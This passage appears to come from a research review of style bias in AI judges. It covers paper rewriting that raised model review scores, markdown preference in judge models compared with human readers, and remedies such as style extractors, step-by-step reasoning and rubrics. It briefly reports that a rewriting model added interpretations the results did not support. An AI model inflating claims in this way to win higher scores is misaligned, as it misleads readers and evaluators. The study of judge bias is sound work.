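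Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a larger gain with newer models. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an automatic review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper. The average score rose by 0.45 points out of 10 across 60 papers, four prompts and three reviewing models, and the process cost about $0.25 per paper.

These gains don't by themselves show that the model reviewers were wrong. The economists in *Writing Matters* also scored edited papers higher by a similar amount, about 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. The comparison is rough because model reviewers may use a narrower part of the scale, and the students' papers may have had more room for improvement than conference submissions.

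Baumann and colleagues accept that rewriting can make a paper more readable, but object that it adds no experiments. They give stronger evidence of error when they report that the rewriting model sometimes added interpretations that the results didn't support. A higher score for such a passage is a mistake, however clear the passage is. But most of the changes were stylistic, and neither experiment had people score the rewritten papers, so it is unclear how much of the gain in score the papers deserved.

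### Formatted answers and human readers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared models with people, but on formatting rather than wording. The test used answers to 50 questions, with each answer written in both plain prose and markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judge models from 2024 and 2025 saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

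Markdown might simply be easier to use. To find out, Soumik and a volunteer chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs:

| Reader | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the people did. The table understates Llama's preference because Llama rated nearly a quarter of the pairs as ties. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the people.

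Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at 13 percentage points. Even a true figure of 70% would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. But that margin covers only the chance variation in 60 verdicts, not differences between readers. Two people, one of them the paper's author, provide almost no information about those differences. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%.

The percentages also don't measure how often a judge is wrong. Suppose that for every answer, 57% of readers prefer the markdown version. A judge that always picked markdown would agree with most readers every time, even though its 100% rate would be 43 points above theirs. Picking markdown is a mistake only when most readers prefer prose.

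The experiment is too small to identify such pairs. The published rates imply that both people chose prose in six pairs and markdown in ten, and disagreed about the remaining 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose prose only once, so it disagreed with both people in at least five of the six. However, two people choosing at random at these rates would both pick prose in five or six pairs. With 20 or more readers for each pair, a researcher could tell a real majority for prose from chance.

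Formatting is also only partly comparable to wording. Headings and bullet points can change how quickly a reader finds something without changing any of the sentences. The benefit of formatting also depends on the task. Claude always chose markdown for mathematical and factual answers but had no preference in creative writing, which is roughly what a sensible editor might do. The result shows that judges' preferences can be much more uniform than people's. But Soumik didn't test formal against casual language, so we can't use the result to estimate how strongly judges prefer plain or formal prose.

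### Remedies and their costs

Changing the instructions has had little effect on how judges respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried several reviewing prompts, and the effects of confident wording stayed the same in direction and significance. When Ji and colleagues told judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average SBI rose from 0.566 to 0.581 and the SRR from 0.504 to 0.551.

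Ji and colleagues had more success with a second model, which they call an extractor. It doesn't extract the substance of an idea or rewrite the text. It tells the judge what style the text has and how far that is from neutral, and adds a warning such as not to reward elaborate language. The table shows each judge's results without and with the extractor, averaged over the three settings:

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
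|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.90 |

All four judges became better at recognising substance, but the two largest also became more sensitive to style. The extractor may have led them to use more of the scale, which would raise both measures. It was also trained on the same kinds of variant used in the test, so it may have learned to recognise the benchmark's hollow and flawed versions. A fairer test would use ideas containing real mistakes that people had made. When a general-purpose model wrote the style warnings instead, the AWR rose to 0.853 but the SBI rose to 0.999, which suggests that the judges overcorrected.

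Soumik measured what remedies do to a judge's accuracy. One made the judge reason step by step before its verdict. A combined remedy added a scoring guide with five criteria and ran the comparison in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts differed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on MT-Bench, where people's votes on ordinary answers are the standard, and LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal:

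| Judge | MT-Bench, no remedy | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar, no remedy | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

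The combined remedy helped three judges on MT-Bench but lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar by 7 to 13 points. People rated about a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, while a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. Reasoning alone didn't lower accuracy for any judge on either test. It also reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. However, it gave GPT-4o a new preference for padded answers, raising its bias score from −0.04 to 0.26.

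A judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. With the combined remedy, Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. An operator who wants to reduce a preference for certain wording has to measure that preference directly, because a gain in accuracy may come from something else.

The preference models that help train chatbots can also be retrained. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds training pairs that target specific biases, since generic pairs may be too alike to help.

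Scoring each quality separately should let a judge reward clear wording under clarity without raising its score for accuracy. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji (2025) found that this significantly improved the judgments of models, particularly on factual accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers. Separate scores don't fully separate wording from content, though. The judges in SciStyleBench scored five qualities separately, and restyling an idea still changed its feasibility score by an average of 0.702.
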